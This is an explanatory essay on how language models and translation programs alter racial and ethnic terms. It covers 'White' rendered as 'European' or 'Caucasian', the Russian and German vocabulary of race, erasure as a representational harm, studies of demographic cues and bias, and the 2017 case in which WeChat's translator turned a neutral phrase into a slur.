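# How language models change racial and ethnic terms when they translate or annotate text about people

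## Race terms across languages and what counts as a substitution

A language model that translates the English sentence "The patient is a White woman" may return a sentence that means "The patient is a European woman". This replaces a race with a place of origin, and someone who sees only the fluent translation has no reason to doubt it. Models make similar changes to the names of other racial and ethnic groups, sometimes replacing a neutral name with an outdated or insulting one.

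A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict which words are likely to come next. When a user supplies a text and names a target language, the model writes the translation piece by piece, basing each piece on the source and on what it has written so far. Because it does not look up each source word in turn, a word in the original may have no counterpart in the translation.

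Annotation means adding labels or descriptions to data about people. A model may fill in a category in a database, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) may write a caption for a photograph. Because a photograph contains no race term, the caption has to supply one or do without, and there is no original text to check it against, as there is in translation. The choice of label can be contentious before any software runs. The Spanish railway operator Renfe published a tender for cameras that would assess, among other things, the "ethnic origin" of people on station platforms. Kayser-Bril, in *Europeans can't talk about racist AI systems. They lack the words*, quotes the sociologist Norma Möllers, who read the phrase as code for race in a crude biological sense. Möllers's mother is Batak, a member of an Indigenous minority in Indonesia, but Möllers said the system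 would register only a brown woman.

A race term is a word or phrase that assigns a person to a racial or ethnic group, such as "White", "Black" or "Roma". A substitution occurs when the output uses a race term for the person that is not an accepted equivalent of the source term. Most of the difficulty in identifying substitutions is deciding which terms are accepted equivalents.

### Why the terms rarely match one to one

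Dictionaries translate "race" into German as *Rasse*, but in the Goethe-Institut's *Race ≠ Rasse*, the literary scholars Anna von Rath and Lucy Gasser advise caution with this translation. German speakers also use *Rasse* for dog breeds, and when applied to people the word carries the old idea that human races exist in nature, whereas much English writing on race treats it as a social classification. Some German translators therefore leave "race" in English.

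In 2018 Veronika Lipphardt and other scholars in Freiburg made a historical version of the same argument in a German newspaper. They argued that "race" in the United States is tied to slavery, the struggle against discrimination and official forms on which people enter their own race, while *Rasse* became entrenched in everyday German during the rise of Nazism. Erbach, Kenyah-Damptey and colleagues (2022) knew of no study that had tested this against actual usage, so they did so in *A comparative corpus study of race and Rasse*. They took American and German newspapers from roughly 1990 to 2019, found the 30 words most strongly associated with "race" or *Rasse* in each decade, and drew 20 random passages for each word, for a total of 1,800 per language. Two German annotators and one American then read the passages together and agreed on what each was about, such as a particular group, or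 race as one way of sorting society alongside gender and religion.

The results did reflect the two words' different histories, with *race* linked to slavery and civil rights and *Rasse* to Nazism. But the team concluded that the meanings may not be as far apart as others had claimed. This casts doubt on the idea that *Rasse* is always a mistranslation, but it doesn't settle whether a translator should use the word on, for example, a hospital form. The team deliberately kept passages about sporting races and animal breeds in the sample, and the words that appear near a term in newspapers are weak evidence of how people feel when someone applies that term to them. *Rasse* also appears in Article 3 of the German constitution. Members of the Green party have proposed replacing it, but anyone quoting the article as it stood at the time of that proposal has to use the word.

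The adjective "racial" is even harder to translate into German. *Rassisch* sounds odd, and translators who want something more cautious sometimes write *ethnisch* ("ethnic"). In the Goethe-Institut article, von Rath and Gasser object that this distorts the meaning. The related noun *Ethnie* is also less neutral than it looks. The anthropologist W. E. Mühlmann introduced it in the 1960s to replace *Rasse* and *Stamm* ("tribe"), and Germans often use the vocabulary of ethnicity only for people who are not white. The German translation of Fatima El-Tayeb's book on race in Europe, which El-Tayeb co-translated, uses two words for "racelessness", meaning roughly "racelessness or racism-lessness".

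Kayser-Bril says that French and German have no expression for "racial justice". Möllers thinks the literal German translation, *Rassengerechtigkeit*, sounds like Nazi language. Kayser-Bril's claim is a little too strong if applied to German vocabulary as a whole, since some anti-racist writers now use *rassifizierte Person* for someone whom others treat as belonging to a race, though not every dictionary includes such words. But German has no settled phrase for "racial justice", so a reviewer should not blame a program for failing to find one.

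*Farbige Menschen* is the obvious German translation of "people of color", but it is wrong. People with experience of racism developed the English term to name themselves and to build alliances between groups. *Farbig* is a euphemism that, as the Black cultural worker Noah Sow explains, white Germans use to suggest politely that a Black person isn't really black. In *Updated Guidance on the Reporting of Race and Ethnicity*, part of the American Medical Association's style manual, Flanagin, Frey and Christiansen (2021) report a concern that the English term hides differences between groups, and they prefer that researchers name the specific groups. A translator may therefore have to translate a disputed term into a language that has no good equivalent.

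In *Translation and Race* (2024), the translation scholar Corine Tachtiris argues that race terms normally lack exact equivalents in other languages. Words for race reflect the history of how each society formed its racial categories, and those histories differ, so no table of equivalents can match both the function and the force of the terms. She cites a study in which Italian readers rated an Italian translation of Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* as less racist than the English original, even though the translation used an Italian slur more often than Conrad used English ones. This was probably because the English slur struck them as worse. Even without perfect matches, some renderings are worse than others. The German *farbig*, for example, is a poor choice for "of color".

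### The word "Caucasian"

The racial sense of "Caucasian" originated at the University of Göttingen in the late eighteenth century. The philosopher Christoph Meiners, who held that races could be ranked, may have been the first to use it, according to Theories of Race's *Christoph Meiners*. His colleague Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, a professor of medicine, adopted the term and gave it scientific standing. In 1795 he divided humanity into five varieties: Caucasian, Mongolian, Ethiopian, American and Malay.

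Blumenbach had little basis for calling white Europeans Caucasian. A skull from the Caucasus reached him in 1793, and according to Theories of Race, he chose the name because the skull resembled German ones. Religion also influenced his choice. According to the University of Göttingen's *Blumenbach and the concept of race*, he expected the first humans to have lived near Mount Ararat, where Noah's Ark supposedly landed, and thought the people of that region were closest to the original form.

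Historians disagree about whether Blumenbach meant to rank human groups. Black Central Europe's *Blumenbach classifies humanity (1795)* describes him as placing them in a hierarchy by aesthetic judgement. The University of Göttingen denies that he proposed any hierarchy and stresses that he opposed slavery and insisted that humans are a single species. Part of the dispute is about the English translation by Thomas Bendyshe, a Victorian believer in racial supremacy, who used "beauty" for several different Latin words that described the symmetry of a skull. The university may favour its own professor, but readers can check the translation against the Latin. The university accepts that Blumenbach treated the Caucasian form as the original from which the others had "degenerated", a word that then meant adaptation to a new climate and diet. Biologists have since abandoned the classification that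 included "Caucasian".

Style guides now reject "Caucasian" for two reasons. For accuracy, Flanagin and colleagues restrict the word to people from the Caucasus region, as does the US National Institutes of Health in *Race and National Origin*. The American Psychological Association's 2020 manual rejects it because of its origin in racist ideologies, according to Royal Roads University's guidance for students.

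Martinez, Andrabi and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Utilization of Race and Ethnicity in Major Epidemiology Journals*, reviewed 414 US studies from 1995 to 2018. They found "Caucasian" in 8 of the 33 schemes for coding race and in 17 of the 129 schemes that combined race and ethnicity. "European" appeared in three. The reviewers had to guess that both words meant "White", because only 4 of the 329 studies with data on race or ethnicity defined either concept. They add that people from the Caucasus may not see themselves as White, and others may not see them as White either.

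AI researchers also use "Caucasian". *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) included "White/Caucasian" among the identities it gave its models. *Aligning to What?* (2025) lists "White", "Caucasian" and "European" together in its word list for detecting open bias. This may be sensible for catching every mention of a group, but a search that treats the three words as one cannot detect when a model has replaced one with another.

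In *A critical period for faces*, a study of how well people recognise faces of other races, McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019) chose "Caucasian" over "White" and "European" because it is the standard term in Australian public discourse, for example when police describe a wanted offender. A model that writes "Caucasian" in such a description has followed local usage, but an editor at an American medical journal would ask for the word to be changed.

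### Five outcomes

A model can treat a race term in five ways when it translates. It may keep the term, which means using an accepted equivalent, though not necessarily a literal one. German now has *Schwarzsein* and *Weißsein* for "Blackness" and "whiteness", although they took years to become usable, according to the Goethe-Institut. Borrowing the original word also counts as keeping the term. Malcolm Ohanwe, who translated JJ Bola's *Mask Off* into German, left "race" in English and explained the decision in an epilogue.

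A geographic substitution replaces a race or ethnicity with a place of origin, as when "White" becomes "European". This changes who is included, since a Black Parisian is European but not White. Under the NIH definition, "White" covers people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa as well as Europe, so "European" would exclude an American of Lebanese descent who counts as White on official forms. *Biomedical Journal Editors Announce New Practices* (Lowry, 2024) summarises new rules from the editors of several biomedical journals, who list race, ethnicity and geographic origin as separate descriptors and do not accept any of them as a stand-in for genetic ancestry. Replacing "Black" with "African American" can cause a similar error. Flanagin and colleagues warn against treating the two terms as interchangeable, since a Black immigrant from the Caribbean may identify as Black but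 not as African American.

An obsolete category is a term from an abandoned racial classification or a superseded usage. "Caucasian" for "White" is the clearest case in American English. In German, *Indianer* for "Native American" repeats a label that colonisers imposed. Von Rath and Gasser noticed that common translation programs offered the dated terms *Bure* and *Kapholländer* for *Afrikaaner*, their spelling of the name for white South Africans of Dutch descent who speak Afrikaans. *Bure* translates back into English as "Boer", which many people now associate with conservative and often racist politics. The Goethe-Institut article names no programs and gives no counts, so the example does not show how often the change occurs.

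The fourth outcome is an insult, such as the Hebrew word *kushi*, which Tachtiris describes as a somewhat pejorative term for Black people of African descent. Using *kushi* to translate "a Black neighbour" would keep the neighbour in the same group but demean him. People have made this kind of change on purpose. Tachtiris cites research by Janko Trupej showing that translators into Slovenian intensified the racism in American books during periods of tension between Yugoslavia and the United States.

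The last kind of change is omission, in which the model drops the race term without replacing it, so that "the Black doctor who treated her" becomes "the doctor who treated her". Human reviewers of machine translations in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) found missing words even where the core content survived, and noted that the model had difficulty with racial references. The reviewers described what they noticed as they read and did not report how many race terms were missing. Omission is easy to overlook because the remaining sentence is usually fluent, and what it still says is true.

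### The test for a substitution

A change to a racial or ethnic term is a substitution if a competent bilingual reader would say that it puts the person in a different group, or keeps them in the same group under a discredited name. Replacing "White" with "European" changes the group. Translating "of color" into German as *farbig* keeps the group but uses a discredited name, as does replacing "White" with "Caucasian" in an American journal. In an Australian police bulletin, "Caucasian" would be acceptable. Omissions need a separate count because they give the reader no new name to judge.

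To judge a race term competently, a reader must know both languages and how the people it names receive it. Tachtiris observes that when translators and editors talk about "the reader" they usually imagine a White one. The translator Yardenne Greenspan has written that many liberal Israelis use *kushi* without realizing that it could offend. A panel of such readers might accept the word even though Israelis of African descent might not, and a test that excluded the latter would miss the insult.

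Readers also don't divide neatly by background. Kaiama Glover translated a Haitian novel full of Vodou and eroticism and presented it to students at two institutions. Students at the elite one, most of whom had no Caribbean origins, were uncomfortable with what they saw as excess. At the other, where the great majority were first-generation Caribbean-Americans, nobody objected. One judge is not enough for contested terms, and any method of counting substitutions needs a rule for handling disagreement between judges.

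The test as stated does not catch the opposite error, in which a model modernises an old term that should stand. A translator who writes "White" wherever Blumenbach's treatise has "Caucasian" offends nobody, but removes the category the treatise set out to establish. Style guides allow older terms in some contexts. *Writing About Race*, a university guide, tells writers to avoid "Caucasian" as a synonym for white "unless in a quotation", and the NIH asks writers who discuss scientific data to use the term used in the research. Old insults need the same care. Von Rath and Gasser criticise the German edition of Achille Mbembe's *Critique of Black Reason* because it renders one historical slur by another throughout, without a note. They say that the two racist words are not the same, and that a translator can mark both as problematic without erasing the difference.

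Some writers and translators think old wording can sometimes be changed. Tachtiris points out that originals are less fixed than their admirers suppose. Roald Dahl agreed in 1971 to revise *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, whose first edition had the Oompa-Loompas found in the African jungle and smuggled to England in packing crates. Françoise Massardier-Kenney and Claire Salardenne, translating the French abolitionist novel *Ourika*, made its Senegalese-born heroine more eloquent because they thought the original patronised her. They published the translation with essays that made the change plain. Khairani Barokka, whom Tachtiris also discusses, wants translators to explain such changes publicly. Disclosure seems the right place to draw the line, because readers who are told about a revision can recover the old wording, whereas a model that modernises silently gives them no sign that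 anything changed.

### Representational harm and erasure

Representational harm comes from how a group is named or portrayed, rather than from the loss of a job, a loan or a service. Stereotyping is one example and erasure is another, though researchers disagree about what erasure covers. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing), Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine papers on the subject. Some of the definitions they found are very broad. One equates erasure with a lack of "adequate representation" of a social group, without specifying what would count as evidence of it. Others fit only one setting. For example, a study of "geographic erasure" compared how often a model completes "I am from" with a given country against that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why those shares should be the standard, and whether the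 result concerns countries or the English speakers in them.

Their own definition of erasure has six parts, which an evaluator has to fill in for each case. Erasure is the *de-emphasis* of a *target* in some *object of analysis*, such as a model's output, that ought to reflect a body of *base knowledge*. The evaluator judges the de-emphasis against a better *alternative*, meaning one that does less to reproduce certain *background conditions*, usually an unjust social or historical pattern.

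In the earlier example of the doctor, the target is the fact that the doctor is Black, and the object of analysis is the translated sentence. The base knowledge is the source text, the alternative is a translation with an accepted word for "Black", and the de-emphasis is the deletion. These five parts are visible in the text, but an evaluator has to argue for the sixth, the background conditions, from outside evidence, perhaps a record of newspapers or histories that left Black professionals out.

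Erasure is easier to identify in translation than in annotation, because a translation cannot erase what the source never mentioned. Liu and colleagues recommend translation to researchers for this reason, but leave open when a divergence in meaning amounts to erasure. For annotation, they repeat an example from earlier work on image tagging, in which software labels a picture of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are all correct, and criticizing them for not conveying why the women were marching depends on a view of what a good label ought to include.

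Describing someone with the wrong identity term can erase their identity, just as leaving the term out can. When the British diver Tom Daley said in 2013 that he was seeing a man and still fancied girls, most newspapers that covered the announcement called him gay, and critics argued that this erased bisexuality. A geographic substitution can have the same effect if the place name replaces an identity stated in the source.

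It is less obvious who is harmed when a model drops "White". White people are often the default group, whose race usually goes unstated while writers name everyone else's, and the NIH warns against language that treats being White as normal or "raceless". Suppose a model drops "White" from one sentence of a news story and keeps "Black" in the next. The dropped term described the White person, but any harm falls on the Black person, who is now the only one whose race is mentioned. Liu and colleagues allow for harm to people other than the target of the erasure. They also encourage researchers to look for erasure in single outputs, whereas most existing work looks only for patterns. A single dropped "White" would be hard to call a harm on its own, though. To show that a model treats White people as the default, an evaluator would need to compare which race terms survive across many sentences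 about different groups.

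## "White" rendered as "European" or "Caucasian"

Russian, Chinese, Spanish, French and Japanese each have an everyday word for a White person that comes from the name of the colour. A model translating "The patient is a White woman" into any of these languages can use that word, so it does not need to change the term to "European". By contrast, a model translating "racial justice" into German has to change the term in some way.

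But each language also has other terms for roughly the same people, used in police descriptions, medical writing or polite conversation. Some of these terms translate into English as "European" or "Caucasian".

| Language | Everyday term | Other terms | Literal English for the other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | *belyi*, *belaya* | *evropeiskoi vneshnosti*; *evropeoid* | "of European appearance"; "Caucasian" or "Caucasoid" |
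| Chinese | *báirén* (白人) | *Ōuměirén* (欧美人); *Gāojiāsuǒrén* (高加索人) | "European or American"; "Caucasian" |
| Spanish | *blanco*, *blanca* | *europeo*; *caucásico* | "European"; "Caucasian" |
| French | *blanc*, *blanche* | *de type européen*; *caucasien* | "of European type"; "Caucasian" |
| Japanese | *hakujin* (白人) | *ōbeijin* (欧米人); *kōkasoido* (コーカソイド) | "European or American"; "Caucasoid" |

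The Chinese *Ōuměirén* and the Japanese *ōbeijin* both combine the characters for Europe, America and person. Speakers often have a White person in mind when they use these words, although a Black American fits the literal meaning just as well. Like the English "Caucasian", the Spanish *caucásico*, the French *caucasien* and the Chinese *Gāojiāsuǒrén* can each mean a White person or someone from the Caucasus. The first three characters of *Gāojiāsuǒrén* spell out "Caucasus" by sound.

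Even the everyday terms *blanco* and "White" don't match perfectly, since many Latin Americans who call themselves *blanco* would not be seen as White by some people in the United States. But a competent bilingual reader would still accept *blanca* as a translation of "White" in a sentence about a patient, and would not accept *europea*.

### The Russian false friend

English "Caucasian" can mean either "white" or "from the Caucasus", and Russian has a separate word for each. The racial term is *evropeoid*, which comes from physical anthropology and is built on the word for Europe. *Kavkazskii* (feminine *kavkazskaya*) means "of the Caucasus", the region that includes Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and part of southern Russia. A Russian who reads that a patient is *kavkazskaya* will think of an Armenian or a Chechen, not an American of Irish descent.

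A translator who follows the sound of "Caucasian" into Russian names a different group, people from the Caucasus, who face widespread prejudice in Russia. Russian racists often call them "black", and neo-Nazi gangs attacked and murdered migrants from the region in the years before a crackdown around 2010. If an American form lists a woman as "Caucasian", meaning that she belongs to the white majority, a Russian reader of the translation would take her to belong to a minority that many Russians do not regard as white.

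Australian police use "Caucasian" to describe wanted offenders, and a literal Russian translation of such a notice could lead readers to look for a man from the Caucasus instead of a White man. In the other direction, Russian news reports use the phrase *kavkazskoi vneshnosti*, "of Caucasus appearance", and translating it as "a Caucasian man" will make most American readers picture a White man. If the report is about a racist attack, they may conclude that the victim was attacked for being White. Translating the phrase as "a man from the Caucasus" avoids the problem.

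### One sentence, there and back

Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original. The table shows three ways "The patient is a White woman" could be translated into Russian and back. These examples are based on dictionary senses, not recorded model outputs.

| Russian version | English on return | Where the term changes |
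|---|---|---|
| *Patsientka — belaya zhenshchina* | The patient is a White woman | Nowhere |
| *Patsientka — evropeika* | The patient is a European woman | On the way into Russian |
| *Patsientka — zhenshchina evropeoidnoi rasy* | The patient is a Caucasian woman | On the way into Russian |

In the second and third routes, the translation back into English is accurate. *Evropeika* does mean "European woman", and *evropeoidnoi rasy* means "of the Caucasoid race". The error occurred in the translation into Russian, so a Russian doctor would already have read a place of origin in one case and an obsolete category in the other. A model could also translate into Russian correctly and then turn *belaya* into "Caucasian" when translating back. Someone who sees only the two English sentences can tell that something changed, but not at which step.

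The error is harder to catch when the English original says "Caucasian". A literal Russian translation of "Caucasian woman" is *kavkazskaya zhenshchina*, which means a woman from the Caucasus. Translating that literally back into English gives "Caucasian woman" again, so the two errors cancel out and a check that compares only the English would pass the translation.

### What researchers have reported

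No published study appears to have counted how often models change "White" to "European" or "Caucasian". Clear reports of this change are also hard to find in the limitations and ethics sections of papers that use models to translate or caption data about people, where one would expect at least a few.

The closest thing to a documented warning is in instructions for human translators. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about six million sentences about people, in English and seven other languages. To save work, the translators translated sentence patterns, nouns and descriptive words separately, and a program combined them. A translator therefore saw the word "Caucasian" in a spreadsheet, without a sentence to show what it meant.

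To solve this, the team attached the intended sense to each descriptive word. For "Caucasian", the worked example in the guidelines, the team gave two senses from an American dictionary, one for the Caucasus and its inhabitants and one for the supposed race, and told the supervising linguist that only the racial sense should be translated. This is sensible and would prevent the Russian mistake, but Russian was not one of the seven languages, which were French, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese.

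A model translating a whole sentence usually has more context than those translators did, though sometimes not much more. "The patient is a Caucasian woman" could describe a white woman or a woman from the Caucasus. The model has to rely on what English writers usually mean, which will normally give the right translation for a record from an American hospital but may give the wrong one for a record from a hospital in Tbilisi.

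Tan and colleagues then used their sentences to test machine translation. They reported gender errors and insults that the translation had added, but not whether it kept the race terms. Their word list also groups "white", "Caucasian", "European", "European-American" and "Middle Eastern" under the label white, so anyone reusing the material to look for substitutions would have to score each word separately.

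The same obstacle appears in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, a study of translation. Its human reviewers noticed trouble with racial references, and it also used keyword lists to search for bias automatically. Its racial list contains "white", "european" and "caucasian", so a simple keyword search would miss a change from "white" to either of the other two.

### Who ends up misdescribed

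"European", in the ordinary sense of someone from Europe, is wrong for most White people in the Americas, Australia and southern Africa. *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (2022) gives some idea of what English speakers mean by "White". It examined which nationalities appeared with which race words in a large collection of questions and answers about photographs. American was the most common nationality for "White" and "Caucasian", at 33%. The researchers took this as a sign of a US point of view in the data, since about 65% of the nationality answers linked to Black people were also American. "European" would be a poor guess at what "White" means in such data.

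The substitution also goes wrong for Europeans who are not White. Suppose a health questionnaire offers the answer "White" and its translation offers "European". A Black woman born in Hamburg can truthfully choose "European", as can members of the many Roma families that have lived in Europe for centuries, while a White Canadian may hesitate. Anyone who pools answers from the two versions will count different groups under one heading and won't be able to tell from the totals.

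The mismatch is larger under the older American definition of White, which includes people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa. The US Office of Management and Budget gave them a separate category in March 2024, but *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) still used the older definition. The paper had models answer maths problems in the role of people from different racial groups, and its instructions to the models included a definition of "White American" taken from US education statistics. If a translation of those instructions rendered "White" as "European", the label would contradict the definition next to it.

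People also change "European" to "White". Some programs guess a person's ethnic background from their name, and *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of coauthorship in computer science, converted the output of several such programs into American-style racial categories. One program's "GreaterEuropean" names became White, except for a Hispanic subgroup, which the program files under Western Europe and the researchers moved to Latinx. For another program, the researchers put Greek names in the Middle Eastern and North African category with Arab and Turkish names, but classified Israeli names as White. As a result, Spanish and Greek names were not classified as White, although both groups are European.

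*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), a study of how image generators depict transgender and non-binary people, surveyed 35 people, of whom 26 called themselves white or Caucasian. Four others gave only a European origin. The researchers counted them as "white/Caucasian" too, reasoning that white is the norm in Europe and that none of the four had identified as a person of colour. People often leave a default group's race unstated, which lets readers assume it. The researchers' guess may well be right for these four people, but as a general rule it would count every Black or Asian European who writes only "French" as White.

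### Where "European" is the ordinary word

A model's use of "European" could be defended as the polite term for white people in some places. This defense has considerable merit. Official statistics in New Zealand use "European" as the name of an ethnic group, and most of the people in it were born in New Zealand. In French Algeria, *Européens* meant the settlers, including those whose families had been in Africa for generations. Russian speakers often describe a person as *evropeiskoi vneshnosti* ("of European appearance"), which listeners take to mean light-skinned, wherever the person was born.

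In such cases a competent bilingual reader would accept "European", so an evaluator should score the term as kept. A scorer who accepted only *belaya* would report substitutions that no Russian reader would notice.

The reply holds only for particular phrases in particular places. In Russian, *evropeiskoi vneshnosti* ("of European appearance") describes how a patient looks, while *evropeika* usually suggests that she comes from Europe. If the Russian text is translated back into English for an American reader, "of European appearance" no longer means what it meant in Russian. "European" is routine on a form in Auckland, but it has a very different history in South Africa, where apartheid signs read "Europeans only." The reply also doesn't apply to *kavkazskii*, which isn't a polite word for a White person anywhere.

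### Whether the choice of word matters to a model

Besides harming human readers, these substitutions may affect another model that later processes the translated record, since it might respond differently to "White", "European" and "Caucasian". The evidence on this is limited.

Some of it comes from an older technology. Before models could interpret a word in its context, many programs stored each word as one fixed list of numbers, called a word vector, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. To compare two words, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*, which is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposing directions. Khan, Saravanan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, did this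 for several race terms and a dozen words for occupations and social types, using three sets of vectors. Two of the sets, GloVe and fastText, gave these values:

| Vectors | Race term | executive | redneck | leader | criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | white | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.434 | 0.354 |
| GloVe | european | 0.459 | −0.203 | 0.459 | 0.318 |
| GloVe | caucasian | −0.190 | 0.320 | 0.169 | 0.034 |
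| fastText | white | 0.286 | 0.404 | 0.286 | 0.382 |
| fastText | european | 0.308 | 0.276 | 0.273 | 0.323 |
| fastText | caucasian | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.277 | 0.352 |

The gap between "european" and "caucasian" in GloVe is 0.65 on "executive" and 0.52 on "redneck", compared with 0.05 and 0.11 in fastText. Taken at face value, these figures mean that "white", "european" and "caucasian" were far from interchangeable in GloVe and fairly close in fastText.

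Neither result deserves much weight. Each spelling gets one fixed vector, so the vector for "white" mixes race with paint, surnames and the White House. The GloVe vectors were also small, with only 50 numbers per word. The program that Khan and colleagues print in their appendix loads the German fastText file. If the same program produced the table, the small gaps in the fastText result reflect how English spellings are used in German text. The comparison is mainly of historical interest and gives little more than a reason to suspect that the words might differ.

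Later models link "White" with Europe even when they aren't translating. In *Marked Personas* (2023), "european" was among the words that statistically distinguished ChatGPT's descriptions of White people, along with "blonde", "golf" and "midwest". The link may also take a narrower form inside a model, since *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that internal signals for "White" pointed towards words such as "Russian" and "Moscow". These associations don't show that models treat "White" and "European" as synonyms, or what happens when one word replaces the other.

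Studies of bias usually signal a user's race in one way, such as a typical first name, and assume that any other signal would have given the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled that the user was Black or White through first names, earlier conversations or a plain statement, and also rewrote the questions in African American English. The correct answer never depended on race. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

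For each question, the team measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue. They then correlated these shifts to check whether two cues for the same group moved the same answers in the same direction, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and plain statements of race, but only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Shifts for Black and White cues of the same type correlated at about 0.98, while shifts for one group across different types of cue averaged 0.66.

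This can reverse an audit's result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured. A researcher using only one cue would have contradicted the majority result across cues about 32% of the time.

The study didn't test whether "White", "European" and "Caucasian" produce different answers. Its plain statements used only "White" and "White American" for White users. Three lists of first names with almost no names in common produced nearly identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99, which suggests that exchanging one item for another of the same kind may change very little. But the result for each list was an average over 200 names, while a mistranslated record contains one word. The study still gives reason to check whether the three terms are equivalent instead of assuming it. This would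 only require running the same questions again with "Caucasian" and "European" in the statement about the user.

The same paper also found that when a prompt contained no cue, the two small models guessed that nearly every user was White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". Losing the word "White" in translation might therefore change the small models' guesses little, while losing "Black" could change them a good deal.

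### Researchers who use the labels themselves

Current research on bias often combines the terms, which makes it impossible to compare them. *Aligning to What?*, the 2025 study that pooled "White", "Caucasian" and "European", put each label into sentences such as "The … person is lazy" and measured the probability the model gave the final word. The researchers attribute the noise in their results to having so few racial labels to work with, and for one model they switched to photographs of people. They may be right, but pooled results can't show whether the noise came from having too few words or from words that behave differently. Test sets made by translation also combine the terms. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025), for example, contrasts "African Americans" with "Caucasian Americans".

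Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, showed 705 dental X-rays to three commercial models and varied only the patient's stated race and sex. One of the labels was "White/Caucasian". The effects were systematic but small, and every shift on the rating scales was less than 6% of the distance between one category and the next. The team warns that different wording for the groups might give different results, and one of their controls supports this. For some models, adding fields that read "Not stated" changed the recommendations compared with leaving the fields out. Replacing "White" with "Caucasian" could easily change them too, though on this evidence the effect on a dental recommendation would probably be slight.

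The same study has a separate label, "Middle Eastern/Arab", for people whom the older American standard counted as White. Anyone who compares its results with health data collected under that standard will therefore be comparing two different White groups.

*Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) defends its use of "Caucasian". Two anaesthetists sorted the people in 4,400 AI-generated pictures of medical staff into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and the paper explains that these terms refer to visible features, not a biological or genetic group. The explanation helps, but the term is still unclear, since a doctor from the Caucasus could count as non-Caucasian under this definition. The label also seems to have added little to the skin-tone ratings, which the reviewers recorded separately on a ten-point scale. On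 average, they judged 68% of the people to be Caucasian and about 71% to have light skin.

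## Neutral group names made offensive or outdated in Chinese, Polish and German

In October 2017, users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat found that its translator sometimes turned a neutral phrase for a Black foreigner into the N-word. Several news organisations tested the app almost immediately, so this is one of the better-documented cases of a translation program adding a racial insult. Other terms are outdated but less likely to offend, such as "Caucasian" on a dental record, which few patients would take as an insult.

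### WeChat and "black foreigner"

Ann James, a Black American theatre director in Shanghai, messaged her Chinese colleagues in English to say she was running late and read their replies through WeChat's built-in translator. According to Sixth Tone's *WeChat Apologizes for Translating ‘Black Foreigner’ as N-Word*, the translator turned one reply into a sentence that called her the N-word and said she was late. eChinacities printed the Chinese original, 黑老外还是迟到, which roughly means "the black foreigner is still late". The phrase for James, *hei laowai*, joins the word for "black" to an everyday word for a foreigner.

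James doubted that her colleague would use a slur, and a bilingual friend confirmed that the original Chinese was neutral. The colleague was shocked to learn how the message had been translated. A recipient without such a friend would have had good reason to blame the sender.

The English-language outlet That's (2017) tried the phrase in the iPhone app. Sometimes the app wrote "black foreigner", sometimes only "foreigner", omitting "black", and sometimes the slur, particularly when the sentence contained a negative adjective. BBC's *WeChat translates 'black foreigner' into racial slur* gives examples from those tests, in which a birthday greeting produced "black foreigner", while sentences with "late" or "lazy" produced the slur. The Guardian's *China's WeChat app translates 'black foreigner' to N-word* (2017) adds "thief" to the list and reports that users got the slur almost exclusively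 in negative sentences. None of these reports gives the number of sentences tested, so the pattern is clear but we can't calculate how often the slur appeared.

A WeChat spokesperson apologised and said the company had fixed the problem immediately after hearing from users. Sixth Tone could still reproduce it on the Wednesday evening, but by 10:45 that night the magazine *That's* reported that the slur was gone, and The Guardian's later tests didn't produce it either. The spokesperson said the app used neural machine translation and that the company was constantly refining the engine, but this doesn't explain the error. James asked why the word was in the translator. One answer is that the program needs the word to translate a novel or a court record that contains it. It is harder to explain why the program produced it here.

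A neural translation program's output depends on context, so the rest of the sentence may have prompted the slur. If the slur often appeared near words like "lazy" and "thief" in the English training text, those words would make it more likely in the output. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, shows this kind of influence in the translation program DeepL. Changing a character's name from Monika to Max in a German short story turned "father" and "mother" into "dad" and "mum" throughout the English version. When Sharkey tried the more formal "Theodore", "father" and "mother" came back. Sharkey used DeepL because it gives the same output for the same input, so a difference can be traced to the word that changed. The examples are few and none concerns race, but they show that a word elsewhere in the text can alter how a program refers to a person.

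Most coverage of the WeChat case overlooked a difference in how the app credited its translations. It usually credited Microsoft Translator when it gave a neutral translation, but named no provider when it gave the slur. The same phrases came out neutral when That's magazine entered them directly into Microsoft's tools. WeChat therefore seems to have used at least two engines, which may partly explain why it translated birthday greetings and complaints differently. Settling this would have required running both kinds of sentence through the unnamed engine, which outsiders could not select.

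eChinacities also points out that *hei laowai* can come across as a slur in a negative sentence. If so, the program may have picked up a real shift in tone. But "the black foreigner is still late" is already a rude way to talk about a colleague in English, and it conveys whatever contempt the Chinese may have held. The N-word adds a history of slavery and segregation that the Chinese phrase doesn't have.

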